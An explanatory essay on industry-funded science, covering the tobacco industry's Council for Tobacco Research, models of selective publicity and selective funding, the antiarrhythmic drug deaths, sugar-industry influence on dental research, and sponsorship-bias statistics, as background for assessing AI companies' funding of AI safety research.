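# Industry-funded research: doubt production in tobacco and safety research in AI

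## What did the tobacco research council fund, and was the science any good?

Industry-funded research is scientific work paid for by a company, or a group of companies, with a stake in the results. It is common in medicine, nutrition, chemistry and computing, and much of it is sound. The best-documented case of its misuse is that of the US cigarette manufacturers. From 1954 until the late 1990s, they funded academic science through a joint body, known for most of that time as the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR), while telling the public that nobody had proved smoking harmful. AI companies now also support outside researchers, through grants, fellowships and free use of their models. Part of that support goes to AI safety, the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it, and much of the resulting work may be technically valuable. Whether the lessons of tobacco apply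 to useful research depends on what exactly went wrong in the tobacco case.

What went wrong is usually called capture, which means that a field or institution puts its funder's interests ahead of its own purpose. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a cancer institute's staff quietly stop proposing studies that might upset a donor, the institute is on the way to capture even if the donor never asked for anything. One symptom is a funding effect, the statistical tendency of sponsored studies to reach results or conclusions that favour the sponsor. Investigators can look for it by comparing sponsored and unsponsored studies of the same question. That comparison will miss agenda-setting, which is influence over which questions researchers study, because a study that nobody carried out has no result to compare. Dependence means relying on a funder for money, computing power, access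 or careers that would be hard to give up.

Doubt production means paying for research, or publicising it selectively, so that a harm appears less settled than the evidence shows. The hope is that AI funding will instead build safety capacity, meaning the people, methods, tools and findings that make it possible to detect or reduce the risks of AI systems. The tobacco research council served a campaign of doubt, but it also paid for some excellent science.

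### Origins

The evidence against cigarettes had grown for years before the companies acted together. Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, published on the association between smoking and lung cancer in 1939, and larger studies of patients followed in 1950. In November 1953 a statistical panel at the British Ministry of Health concluded that the association was real, with a strong presumption that it was causal. A month later, Ernst Wynder and colleagues in the United States reported producing tumours in mice by painting their skin with cigarette tar.

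In the middle of that December, the heads of the largest cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and took advice from John W. Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that it would be better to support science than to shun it, since money for research would also amplify the scientists who doubted the link. For *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (Science, 1996), Jon Cohen investigated the industry's grants and found a 1954 Hill & Knowlton memorandum that describes the underlying purpose of any activity at that stage as "reassurance of the public". The firm wanted people to learn that "weighty scientific views" considered the case against cigarettes unproven.

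On 4 January 1954 the companies announced their new Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC), which became the Council for Tobacco Research ten years later. Their advertisement, headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", ran in 448 newspapers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding*. In it, the companies accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to investigate all phases of tobacco use and health, and said that experts with no interest in the cigarette industry would screen the proposals. The committee's private purpose was to reassure the public, but the companies had to keep these promises at least partly, because scientists of no standing could not have reassured anybody.

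The committee accordingly chose Clarence Cook Little as its first scientific director. He was a distinguished geneticist and former president of the University of Michigan who had pioneered the inbred laboratory mouse and studied heredity as a factor in cancer. One of his deputies, Robert Hockett, came from the sugar industry's research foundation. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that sugar companies set up the foundation in 1943 to fund research that supported their position. An early press notice, *Tobacco Industry Group Gives Research Grants*, describes some of the committee's grants. Some grantees would study tobacco directly, for instance how the blood vessels of patients with vascular disease respond to smoking. Others would study cancer from chemicals and viruses in germ-free animals, or environmental influences on cancer in children and tuberculosis patients.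 All of these were reasonable things to study in the 1950s.

### Grants-in-aid and special projects

The fullest description of how the council worked is the *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, more than 200 pages of written questions and answers. The cigarette companies submitted it as evidence in 2005, at the trial of a racketeering suit that the US government had brought against them and the council in 1999. McAllister, a biochemist, had joined the council in 1983 and become its scientific director in 1991. He had never worked for a tobacco company, but he was still a consultant to the council when he testified, and he had already appeared as a witness for it at seven trials. His account needs to be read as a defence witness's, but it is detailed and in places helps the government's case.

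The council gave out most of its money as grants-in-aid. Scientists at universities and hospitals proposed projects, a Scientific Advisory Board of outside researchers rated the proposals by secret ballot, and the scientific director funded the highest-ranked ones. Grants lasted one year, but the board expected most projects to take three, and renewal required only reasonable progress. The selection process was close to that of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Peter Vogt, a respected cancer virologist who sat on the board and had also held a council grant, told Science that it was "as clean a study section as I've ever served on", using the NIH's term for a panel that reviews grant proposals.

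The companies set the council's budget and supplied its chairmen. SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* records that Henry Ramm, who took over in 1971, had spent 24 years at R.J. Reynolds, and that Addison Yeaman, who followed in 1975, had spent 36 at Brown & Williamson and been its general counsel. According to McAllister, the directors left the choice of grants to the scientists, with one exception. In 1978 they authorised the council's lawyers to check that projects fell within its legally permitted activities. For several years those lawyers, who also represented at least one of the companies, reviewed some of the applications. McAllister presented this as a routine legal check, but the public believed that only scientists were reading the proposals.

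The special projects bypassed the advisory board. Between 1966 and 1991, about $18 million went to 139 projects that the tobacco companies and their attorneys had picked, according to records that Science drew on. James Glenn, then the council's president, told Congress in 1994 that the council had merely acted as administrative agent for the companies and attorneys. Ernest Pepples, a senior lawyer at Brown & Williamson, had been more open about the projects' purpose in a 1978 memorandum, where he wrote that they served to find scientists and doctors who might appear as industry witnesses in lawsuits or before legislators.

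Papers that leaked from Brown & Williamson in 1994 let reporters at the Los Angeles Times trace how the grants were approved. Attorneys at two outside law firms wrote to ask the companies' top lawyers to approve a grant for a named researcher. At least some of the grants went to people studying other explanations for smokers' heart disease and lung cancer. After Henry Rothschild of Louisiana State University failed to win an ordinary grant in 1981, the lawyers paid for his work on genetic and environmental factors in lung cancer. He later testified for the industry in Congress. Carl Seltzer, formerly of Harvard, toured Australia in 1979 telling newspapers and television stations that smoking did not cause heart disease, and one of the law firms reported to Pepples that the visit had been "a great success". Rothschild told the paper that he did not think anyone had restricted his findings,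 and Seltzer said that the council had also supported research contrary to the companies' interests. Both may have been right, since the lawyers had little need to constrain scientists if they could choose them by the views they already held.

Theodor Sterling, an epidemiologist at Simon Fraser University in Canada, received the most special-project money, $5.8 million between 1968 and 1990, or close to a third of the total. Sterling reviewed the statistics behind the estimates of smoking deaths and argued that the estimates were far too high. He told Science that until recently he had not known attorneys were involved. The same article describes a 1992 ruling in which Judge H. Lee Sarokin contrasted the ordinary grants, which he found generally unrelated to the core health issues, with the special projects, which bore directly on the hazards of smoking. In his view, the industry gave the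 sensitive work to attorneys because it expected to withhold any bad results as privileged attorney-client communications.

Few people now defend the special projects. But they made up roughly 5% of the council's spending, and the rest is harder to judge.

### The case for the science

McAllister put the council's research spending from 1954 to 1999 at about $317 million, unadjusted for inflation and excluding the special projects. More than $300 million went to 1,335 grants-in-aid for about 1,200 investigators at some 300 institutions. The rest paid for about 30 research contracts, 292 scientific conferences and fellowships. The grantees published at least 6,400 articles acknowledging the council, the great majority in peer-reviewed journals and many in the best ones. These numbers come from an interested party, but they are based on annual reports that the council sent to every US medical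 school, and the press reported similar totals in the mid-1990s from the records then available.

At least 35 grantees belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. McAllister counted seven Nobel laureates among the grantees, and the dates he gave for their grants and prizes are listed below.

| Laureate | Years of CTR support | Nobel Prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baruj Benacerraf | 1972–1974 | Medicine, 1980 |
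| Stanley Cohen | 1987–1993 | Medicine, 1986 |
| Harold Varmus | 1984–1986 | Medicine, 1989 |
| Ferid Murad | 1978–1989 | Medicine, 1998 |
| Louis Ignarro | 1997–1999 | Medicine, 1998 |
| Avram Hershko | 1992–1994, 1997–1999 | Chemistry, 2004 |
| Aaron Ciechanover | 1992–1997 | Chemistry, 2004 |

Tobacco money achieved less than the table suggests. Cohen's funding began the year after his prize, and Ignarro's began the year before his. Hershko and Ciechanover won theirs for working out how cells tag unwanted proteins for destruction, but they did the decisive experiments around 1980, a decade or more before the council supported them. Benacerraf told Science there was no evidence he had personally received the money, which he believed had supported other people in his department. The strongest example is Murad, who held council grants for eleven years, published about 40 papers that acknowledge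 them, and made his name with the same subject, nitric oxide as a signal in the heart and blood vessels. The council was also often one of several funders, since more than half of the 6,400 articles also acknowledge a government agency or public health body. The table does show that the advisory board could pick outstanding scientists and that they were willing to accept the council's money.

Health authorities relied on council-funded research in their case against cigarettes, and their citations are better evidence of its quality because they had no wish to flatter the industry. The Surgeon General's 1964 report, the US government's first comprehensive finding that smoking causes lung cancer, cited 38 publications from TIRC grants. The Surgeon General's reports from 1966 to 1994 cited council-funded work about 450 times. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate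 cigarettes as drug-delivery devices in 1996, it cited 114 papers by council grantees in support of its conclusions. McAllister made these counts himself by matching titles, and some of the citations may be incidental.

Grantees also reported results that were unwelcome to the industry. John Minna, of the University of Texas, published evidence in 1994 that nicotine suppresses the self-destruction of lung cancer cells, one of the body's defences against tumours. Eric Tang, in Houston, helped identify how benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in cigarette smoke, disables p53, a gene that protects against cancer. Earlier grantees had contributed to what became the main theory of how smoking causes emphysema. These examples cannot rule out a funding effect. Ruling one out would require comparing the council's studies with similar ones funded by others. But the examples make it hard to say that the grant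 programme bought favourable answers, and McAllister's testimony is persuasive on that point.

### What the grants left alone

Critics complained mainly about relevance. Science observed that most of the grants had little obvious connection with the health effects of smoking. Many dealt with basic questions such as how cells regulate their genes. The council's own history partly explains this.

In the 1970s the council did pay for a direct test. It spent nearly $12 million on contracts with Microbiological Associates, a commercial laboratory in Maryland, which tried to find a strain of mouse that would develop lung cancer from inhaling smoke. In earlier experiments the animals had buried their noses in their fur, or licked the smoke residue off it and become ill, so the laboratory strapped each mouse into a harness with a rubber cup over its nose. After years of testing, the rates of lung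 cancer in exposed and unexposed mice did not differ significantly, and the board let the last main contract run out at the end of 1980. Critics have alleged that the companies or their lawyers forced the decision. McAllister found no support for this in the records, and he pointed out that the Surgeon General's 1982 report also gave such experiments a low priority.

The council and the 1982 report agreed less than it seems. The report recommended moving on because the evidence from human smokers was already compelling and the animals did not inhale as smokers do. The council moved on while its sponsors were still telling the public that the question was open. It then concentrated on the mechanisms of cancer, heart disease and lung disease. McAllister had described a series of these projects, including those of Hershko, Murad and Ignarro, as relevant to smoking and health, but when asked,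 he agreed that none had used tobacco or tobacco smoke in the laboratory. He argued that if no animal would serve as a model, studying the diseases themselves was the best way to learn how tobacco contributes to them, and that biomedical science everywhere was moving in the same direction.

This is a respectable scientific argument. But research of this kind could show how smoking does its damage and had little bearing on whether it does, which the Surgeon General's committee had settled in 1964. The industry's spokesmen treated the two questions as one. Glenn told Congress in 1994 that no one had been able to demonstrate that smoking in itself causes any disease, and in the same testimony recommended the council's basic research as the best opportunity for understanding diseases "statistically associated with smoking". On that reasoning, every new detail of cell biology counted as progress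 towards an answer, while the question stayed open. Excellent basic research suited that position better than bad studies, which other scientists would have discredited.

It is harder to say how far the companies steered the board towards such work. The government's best-known document on this is a March 1980 letter from Robert Seligman, a Philip Morris scientist, to Alexander Spears at Lorillard, which lists three "subjects to be avoided": new tests for whether substances cause cancer, attempts to relate human disease to smoking, and experiments using large doses of a carcinogen to show an additive effect of smoking. McAllister testified that, as far as he could determine, the council never received the letter. He added that it kept funding work in the first two areas after 1980. In the third, he said, it continued existing projects until 1981, when the board dropped them because the doses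 of carcinogen had to be so high that the results had little bearing on smoking.

Something similar happened with an enzyme called AHH, which some researchers hoped would identify people especially susceptible to cancer. In January 1978, a Philip Morris scientist recommended internally that the council stop funding human studies of it. That April, after a conference whose chairman called it the worst scientific meeting he had ever attended, the advisory board decided that the subject deserved little further money, though some grants continued for several years. The board's minutes record an ordinary scientific reason for the decision, but the timing looks suspicious. The documents in the testimony don't show whether company opinion reached the board or merely coincided with its view.

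The board also appears to have surprised its sponsors. In 1977 Pepples wrote that he was "somewhat jarred" to learn that the council was paying for tests that tried to produce tumours in mice with condensed smoke. The Los Angeles Times found that he called these "red light" tests, whose existence would burden the industry if revealed in a hearing or a trial. In the same year Robert Heimann, the president of American Tobacco, complained that research contracts were ruining the council's objectivity, since an independent advisory board would no longer have full control of the research and the money. Most of the contracts involved making animals inhale smoke. Whatever Heimann's motives, ending them would have cut back the part of the programme most likely to produce a damaging result.

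So the internal papers are good evidence of what the companies wanted but weaker evidence that they got it by giving orders, which they may not have needed to do. They had decided that the council would stay out of product development, which McAllister acknowledged was off limits, and would spend most of its money on proposals from academic scientists, who were building careers in molecular biology. John Craighead, a pathologist who left the board in 1977, later testified that he had resigned because the council put too much emphasis on the basic causes of disease and too little on tobacco. McAllister replied that Craighead's resignation letter mentioned only other commitments and that Craighead later asked to come back.

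Many scientists who received grants for basic biology would have worked on genes or receptors whoever paid them, and the NIH was funding the same kind of science, so not every such grant took the place of a study of smoking. The case for agenda-setting is stronger for the programme as a whole. The council promised in 448 newspapers to investigate tobacco and health, but it spent most of its money on questions whose answers could not embarrass its founders, even if each scientist chose freely what to study.

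### What the court found

Accounts of the racketeering case often confuse two kinds of document. The first is the government's argument. The U.S. Department of Justice (2003) set out proposed findings before the trial, including a section on public relations and the TIRC, and filed a further set after it, in August 2005. According to a summary on the Tompkins County Health Department's website, the government, as plaintiff, concluded that the evidence, from 58 live witnesses and more than 10,000 documents, proved a "massive 50-year scheme to defraud the American public". The accusations McAllister was answering, about AHH and tests on the components of smoke, also come from the government's proposed findings.

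Judge Gladys Kessler decided *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* without a jury. Kessler (2006) ruled that the defendants had devised and carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in most of the areas the government alleged. The 1,742-page opinion discusses the council at length and classes its special projects as joint research activity directed by the companies' executives and lawyers. Kessler is fairer to the early committee than many later accounts, because she found that scientists had not reached a consensus on the link between smoking and disease before 1964, and that the Surgeon General's report of that year represented one. But she also found that the companies' campaign to deny and distort the link had begun in the 1950s, when they already recognised it in their internal documents.

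Her finding 155, reproduced by SourceWatch, concerns a May 1972 memorandum from Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm. Panzer told the institute's president that for nearly twenty years the industry had relied on a single holding strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". This is an unusually plain statement of doubt production, yet Panzer named encouraging objective scientific research as part of the strategy. He then proposed a campaign to persuade people that other explanations were at least as probable, including differences in heredity and lifestyle between smokers and non-smokers.

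Kessler found that different defendants at different times "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed scientific reports (finding 4034, quoted in a 2009 blog post, *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco*). The finding covers all the defendants over about fifty years, including the companies' own laboratories, so it does not establish that the advisory board's grantees were treated this way. Kessler also held, in a passage Mooney quotes in *Seven Days to Go*, that lawyers had directed scientists on what they should and should not research. This closely fits the special projects but fits the grants-in-aid much less well, except perhaps in the years after 1978 when lawyers read some of the applications.

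The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* imposed liability on two counts of the complaint, but its remedies did not extend to the council. Settlements with the American states had already required the companies to dissolve it in 1998, and *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that the 2006 ruling also barred them from re-creating it in form or function. An appeals court affirmed part of the judgment and vacated part of it in 2009, and the U.S. Surgeon General's history of tobacco litigation records that the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2010.

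### Why the companies wanted good science

Pepples explained the value of the council to his superiors in September 1978. A cigarette manufacturer needed to know the state of the science, he wrote, but research it did in-house or under its own contract could, if it went wrong, "become the smoking pistol in a lawsuit". His solution, the Los Angeles Times reported, was to have the council do the work "in a non-directed and independent fashion". If an independent grantee reported an adverse finding, the companies could dispute it as they would any other outside research.

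Gary Friedman, an epidemiologist in California, used a grant from the tobacco research council for a study that found more heart disease in smokers than in non-smokers, and published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1979. The council then took the unusual step of issuing a press release saying that the study had not made "any suggestion of cause and effect". Friedman told *Science* that the release was inappropriate from a supposedly unbiased funder, though he thought it went too far to say, as one critic did, that the council had "trashed" him. The study was published in full, and only the publicity around it served to keep the question open.

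The grantees' reputations were useful to the tobacco companies whatever the research found. In lawsuits over smokers' deaths, industry lawyers cited the companies' support for the council as proof of an honest search for the truth. In 1994 a committee at Massachusetts General Hospital objected that the companies had named grantees, board members and their institutions when defending such cases, implying that these people thought the link between tobacco and disease still needed establishing. The committee accepted that the council had not interfered directly with anybody's research, but concluded that it "nonetheless exploited their reputations". The hospital barred its researchers from taking the council's money, largely because of the committee's report. As late as the 2005 trial, McAllister brought a chart of American institutions that had received grants.

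The industry made the same argument to less expert audiences. In 1990, 26 years after the Surgeon General's report, R.J. Reynolds wrote to the principal of a New York school whose fifth-graders had sent the company letters about the dangers of smoking. According to Science, the company said that the industry had set up the council in a sincere attempt to find out what harm smoking might do, if any, and that despite all the research, scientists still did not know the cause of the diseases in question. The company could make this argument without a false result from any laboratory, as long as the research existed and respectable people were doing it.

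Kenneth Warner, a health economist at the University of Michigan, called this "innocence by association" and thought the scientists involved had no idea how they were lending their names. But some did, including Harold Varmus, who became director of the NIH. He told Science that he had felt uncomfortable taking the money even in the 1980s and had not wanted the companies "laying claim" to him, but his laboratory was deeply in debt. This was an ordinary kind of financial dependence, and it left no visible mark on his research. Members of the advisory board said they were helping young investigators at a time when federal grants were scarce, and they probably were.

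McAllister's figures show that the council's defenders were mostly right to deny that it paid for worthless or dishonest work, except in the special projects. But the critics were right that the companies used honest work to make a settled question look open, and the figures don't count against this, because good research suited that purpose better than bad. Showing that any other funder pays for useful research is likewise not enough to defend it. One would also need to know which questions it did not fund and what it told everyone else about the research it had paid for.

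## How can funding mislead when every funded study is sound?

Honest research could serve the tobacco companies because hardly anyone forms a view of a subject from a single study. Doctors, officials and journalists see only some of the published research, and that research covers only some of what scientists could have studied. A funder who influences either selection can change what people conclude, even if every result is correct.

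### Publicising some of the results

It is hard to tell from history how much the tobacco companies' publicity mattered. Regulation came slowly, but that may also have been because smoking was popular and the industry gave money to politicians. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) therefore uses a computer model to run the same events with and without a propagandist.

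In the model, a group of scientists compares two options, such as two medical treatments. They all know that option A succeeds half the time. Option B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either better or worse than A by a given margin. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times, while those who favour A use A and learn nothing new from it. All of them then update their confidence on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

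A second group, the policy makers, start out sceptical of B. They do no experiments and learn from some or all of the scientists. To get them to prefer A, the propagandist looks through all the scientists' results, picks out those in which B happened to do badly, and passes these genuine results on to every policy maker.

Some such results will occur by chance alone. Suppose B really succeeds 60% of the time. A scientist who tries it ten times should expect six successes, but about 17% of ten-trial studies will show fewer than five and so make B look worse than A. Only about 2% of 100-trial studies will show fewer than 50 successes. The table below applies this to a research community that can afford 600 trials in all.

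| Division of the 600 trials | Chance that a study makes B look worse than A | Expected number of misleading studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 studies of 10 trials | 17% | 10 |
| 30 studies of 20 trials | 13% | 4 |
| 12 studies of 50 trials | 6% | 0.7 |
| 6 studies of 100 trials | 2% | 0.1 |

In every row, B succeeds about 360 times in 600, so anyone who read all the studies would reach the right answer. But the propagandist would find about ten studies to publicise in the first community and probably none in the last.

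These ten studies out of 60 have a large effect. They average 3.6 successes each, or about 36 successes and 64 failures in all. For somebody deciding whether B's success rate is 60% or 40%, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that B is the better option by 1.5 for each success and divides them by 1.5 for each failure. The ten studies contain 28 more failures than successes, so they divide the odds by 1.5 to the power of 28, or roughly 85,000. An ordinary study, with six successes and four failures, multiplies the odds by only 1.5 squared, or 2.25. A policy maker would have to hear directly from about 14 of the 60 scientists to cancel out the propagandist. One who hears from only five will end up almost certain that B is worse.

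In simulations over a wide range of settings, Weatherall and colleagues found that the scientists reached the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. Policy makers did better if they listened to more scientists or if the studies were larger. Adding scientists to the field often made matters worse, because policy makers could still follow only a few while the propagandist had more stray results to collect. Where the propagandist was winning, a long scientific debate misled policy makers further, because each round gave the propagandist new material.

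In a second version of the model, the propagandist pays for research and publishes only the convenient results. Small studies are again the most useful. With money for 1,000 trials, a propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish the 400 or so failures. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B and leave nothing to publish. But the authors concluded that sharing other people's results is often the better strategy, especially in a large field with a difficult problem. It costs less, and nobody can dismiss the results as industry-funded. The tobacco companies' research committee shared other people's results from its first year, when it sent a pamphlet on the "cigarette controversy" to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers.

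In another version of the model, a well-meaning journalist replaced the propagandist and reported one result for each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random, and much more slowly than if they had seen every result.

The policy makers in this model take each result at face value and never ask why somebody is sending it to them. Someone who knew that the sender had thrown away all the favourable results would give the rest little weight. The authors accept that such discounting might help, but point out that propagandists often are, or pass for, credentialed scientists. They also say that a model cannot establish what happened with tobacco, and their own findings add a reason for doubt, because selective sharing works poorly when the true effect is large. Heavy smokers get lung cancer many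 times as often as non-smokers, and few competent studies of patients would have missed that by chance. The companies probably gained more from influencing who did research, and on what, than from selective sharing.

### Funding people who already agree

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe a mechanism in which a company looks for researchers whose methods already tend to favour its product and pays them to do more of the same work. This mechanism does not depend on chance results. Their example is a class of heart drugs.

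In the late 1970s, cardiologists knew that an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, preceded most heart attacks, and many hoped that suppressing arrhythmias with drugs would prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that the drugs sometimes made arrhythmias worse, and he thought the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged the drugs by whether the patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and judged the drugs by whether they suppressed the arrhythmia. Suppression is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters to patients. It was useful because a trial could show suppression within days or weeks, while a trial of survival would take years and cost far more.

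Drug companies sought academic partners such as Morganroth and Winkle. The companies convened a conference on how the FDA should evaluate these drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that counting deaths would be unreasonably expensive, and another that Lown's system for grading patients by risk was unsuitable for research. Cardiologists who disagreed were in the audience, but none spoke from the stage. Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously, and the companies then cancelled his contracts. Researchers who stayed with the convenient method kept their funding, published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. During the early 1980s, suppression of arrhythmia became the normal measure of success, even among cardiologists who took no industry money.

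In 1989 a randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported that patients who took the heart-rhythm drugs it tested were much more likely to die than those who did not. Doctors had been prescribing these drugs widely, and the lowest estimates of the number killed are in the tens of thousands.

The earlier studies had correctly reported that the drugs suppressed arrhythmias. The mistake was to treat this as evidence that the drugs saved lives. It also seems that no one had changed their views for money. Holman and Bruner note that Morganroth had already advocated in 1978 the same methods he advocated in 1986, after years of industry support. Many industry-funded researchers had leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger. Surrogate endpoints remained common in other branches of cardiology. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*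 covers 192 trials that compared a cholesterol-lowering statin with another drug, sometimes a second statin. About half of them declared industry funding, and 189 reported only surrogate outcomes.

Selective funding could make one method dominate a field without changing any scientist's mind. In a hypothetical field of 100 laboratories, 50 use a method that makes a product look good and 50 use one that does not. Companies fund only the first group, which doubles with each round of funding as its members train students who open their own laboratories. After three rounds, the first group has 400 laboratories and the second still has 50, so the share using the favorable method has risen from half to eight in nine. Everyone in the larger group can truthfully say that money never affected their views.

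Now suppose a public agency tries to restore the balance with 90 grants, which it awards in proportion to how much research each group does. The first group will get 80 grants and the second will get 10. If the agency ignored the growth that industry had paid for, it would give each group 45.

Holman and Bruner tested this idea in a simulation of 20 researchers comparing a better treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, with a worse one, which succeeds 45% of the time. Each researcher's method may exaggerate or understate either success rate. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement learns a method from one of the others, most often a productive one. A company funds anyone whose method makes the worse treatment look sufficiently good, which lets them run more trials. Even small amounts of this funding clearly reduced the chance that the community would settle on the better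 treatment. That chance fell further when a public agency also funded the most productive researchers without asking how they had become so productive. It rose considerably when the agency ignored industry-paid trials in judging applicants.

In the simulation, selection had no effect if all the researchers used equally accurate methods, because the company then had no one to single out. So the danger is greatest in fields where researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure what they care about. The model leaves out the eventual remedy in the heart-drug case, a trial with the right endpoint, which came ten years after Lown's warning.

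### Sugar and tooth decay

A company can also benefit from correct research that answers a different question. Weatherall and colleagues mention Wilhelm Hueper of the US National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The tobacco companies' research committee supported his work on asbestos. His finding was important, and it was also welcome to the tobacco industry, which wanted people to think about causes of lung cancer other than smoking.

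The sugar industry was more ambitious and tried to influence the priorities of a government research programme. Cristin Kearns, Stanton Glantz and Laura Schmidt reconstructed the episode in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* from 319 documents among the papers of Roger Adams, a chemist who had sat on the industry's scientific advisory board. By 1950 the industry's Sugar Research Foundation had acknowledged in its annual report evidence linking sugar to tooth decay, and that most dentists had wanted people to eat less of it. The foundation aimed instead to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake".

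In 1966 the US National Institute of Dental Research began planning a programme meant to eliminate tooth decay within a decade. By 1967 its three main approaches were making decay-causing bacteria less harmful, delivering fluoride, and changing people's diets. The work on diet threatened sugar companies most. Robert Stephan, one of the institute's scientists, was developing an animal test that could rank ordinary foods and drinks by how much decay they caused, and foods containing sucrose (table sugar) were likely to rank near the top.

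Between 1967 and 1970, sugar, chocolate and confectionery companies paid for research in England on two ways of making sugar less harmful: a vaccine against tooth decay, and dextranase, an enzyme that breaks up the sticky material in dental plaque. Both ideas were reasonable to investigate, and the institute had done so. But a vaccine had already failed in hamsters, and Neil Jenkins, a British dental professor whom the foundation invited to review the field in June 1969, was sceptical about both approaches.

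The institute's steering committee met in October 1969 to consider research priorities. That month the foundation convened its own panel, which included eight of the committee's nine members. The exception was Robert Fitzgerald, whose research had identified sucrose as the leading cause of one common kind of cavity. Late that year the foundation sent the institute a report with its recommendations, in which it accepted that sugar causes decay but played down the feasibility of getting people to eat less.

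The National Caries (tooth decay) Program issued its first request for research proposals in early 1971. Kearns and colleagues compared the request with the foundation's report line by line. They found that 78% of the report had gone into the request, where it made up 110 of the 274 lines on research priorities (40%). About a third of those lines were copied word for word, and the others were close paraphrases. The table gives the main proposals and what became of them.

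| Approach | Industry report, 1969 | Government programme, 1971 | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dextranase | Yes | Yes | Mouth rinses failed in human studies by 1976 |
| Vaccine | Yes | Yes | No vaccine came into general use |
| Phosphates added to food | Yes | Yes | Ineffective; the institute had ended its trials by 1978 |
| Fluoride applied to teeth | Yes | Yes | One of the two most successful approaches |
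| Protective sealants | Yes | Yes | The other most successful approach |
| Test ranking foods by the decay they cause | No | No | The institute took it up in 1977 |

The food test had supporters. The foundation's own panel recommended a study of how much decay different foods cause, but the foundation left it out of its list of major approaches. At a conference that the institute's task force held in March 1970, Basil Bibby, a member of the steering committee, reviewed twelve possible methods, aiming to warn parents about the most destructive snacks. Participants disagreed about which was best, but nobody argued against developing one. A year later, the request for proposals did not include the test.

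The omission mattered because the institute was the main funder of dental research in the United States. Bibby recalled in 1990 that it had approved only "one or two small research grants" on the subject. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates advertising, proposed restricting advertisements to children for foods that cause decay. The proposal failed in large part because of lobbying, but the lack of a standard test also weakened it. Experts agreed on a test in 1985, with the industry's input, but approved it only for showing that a product was safe for teeth.

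The 78% figure may exaggerate the industry's influence. In September 1969, before the foundation had submitted anything, the institute's scientific director, Richard Greulich, told an industry symposium that eliminating sucrose would solve the problem in theory but was "not practical as a public health measure". The institute's committee reviewed a similar list of approaches in October. The foundation had consulted most of the committee before writing its report, so the report may have repeated some of the institute's own views. Kearns and colleagues could not establish why the institute thought reducing sugar was impractical, because they had the papers of only one trade association and could not interview the people involved.

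The foundation could still have an effect without changing anybody's mind, because the officials already preferred a technical solution. The industry made that preference easier to act on by supplying draft text and a panel of experts. Similarly, when the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, the companies used their seats on the planning committee to oppose projects that threatened them, such as programmes to help people stop smoking.

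The sugar case resembles AI safety more closely than the tobacco research council does. The sugar industry favoured research meant to reduce the harm its product did, and some of that research succeeded. A 1980 survey found that tooth decay among American children had fallen by more than 30% since the early 1970s, though 64% still had some.

### How common is this?

Historians tend to write about the worst cases, so we should also look for the same effects in larger samples. Medicine has the best data on the funding effect. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviews 75 papers, each of which compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The review was published by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. The 75 papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption,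 the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At the first ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent studies favour a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies will. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harms and could not tell whether the two groups differed.

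They also checked whether the sponsored studies used worse methods. They found no difference on most of the standard measures, including how researchers assigned patients to treatments and how many patients those researchers lost track of. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who is getting which treatment. The main weakness of the sponsored studies was that their conclusions agreed less often with their own results.

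The usual quality checks mostly miss whatever favours the sponsor. One likely explanation is the choice of comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (Akl and Khamis, 2019) cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be excellent and still not show doctors whether a competitor's drug works better.

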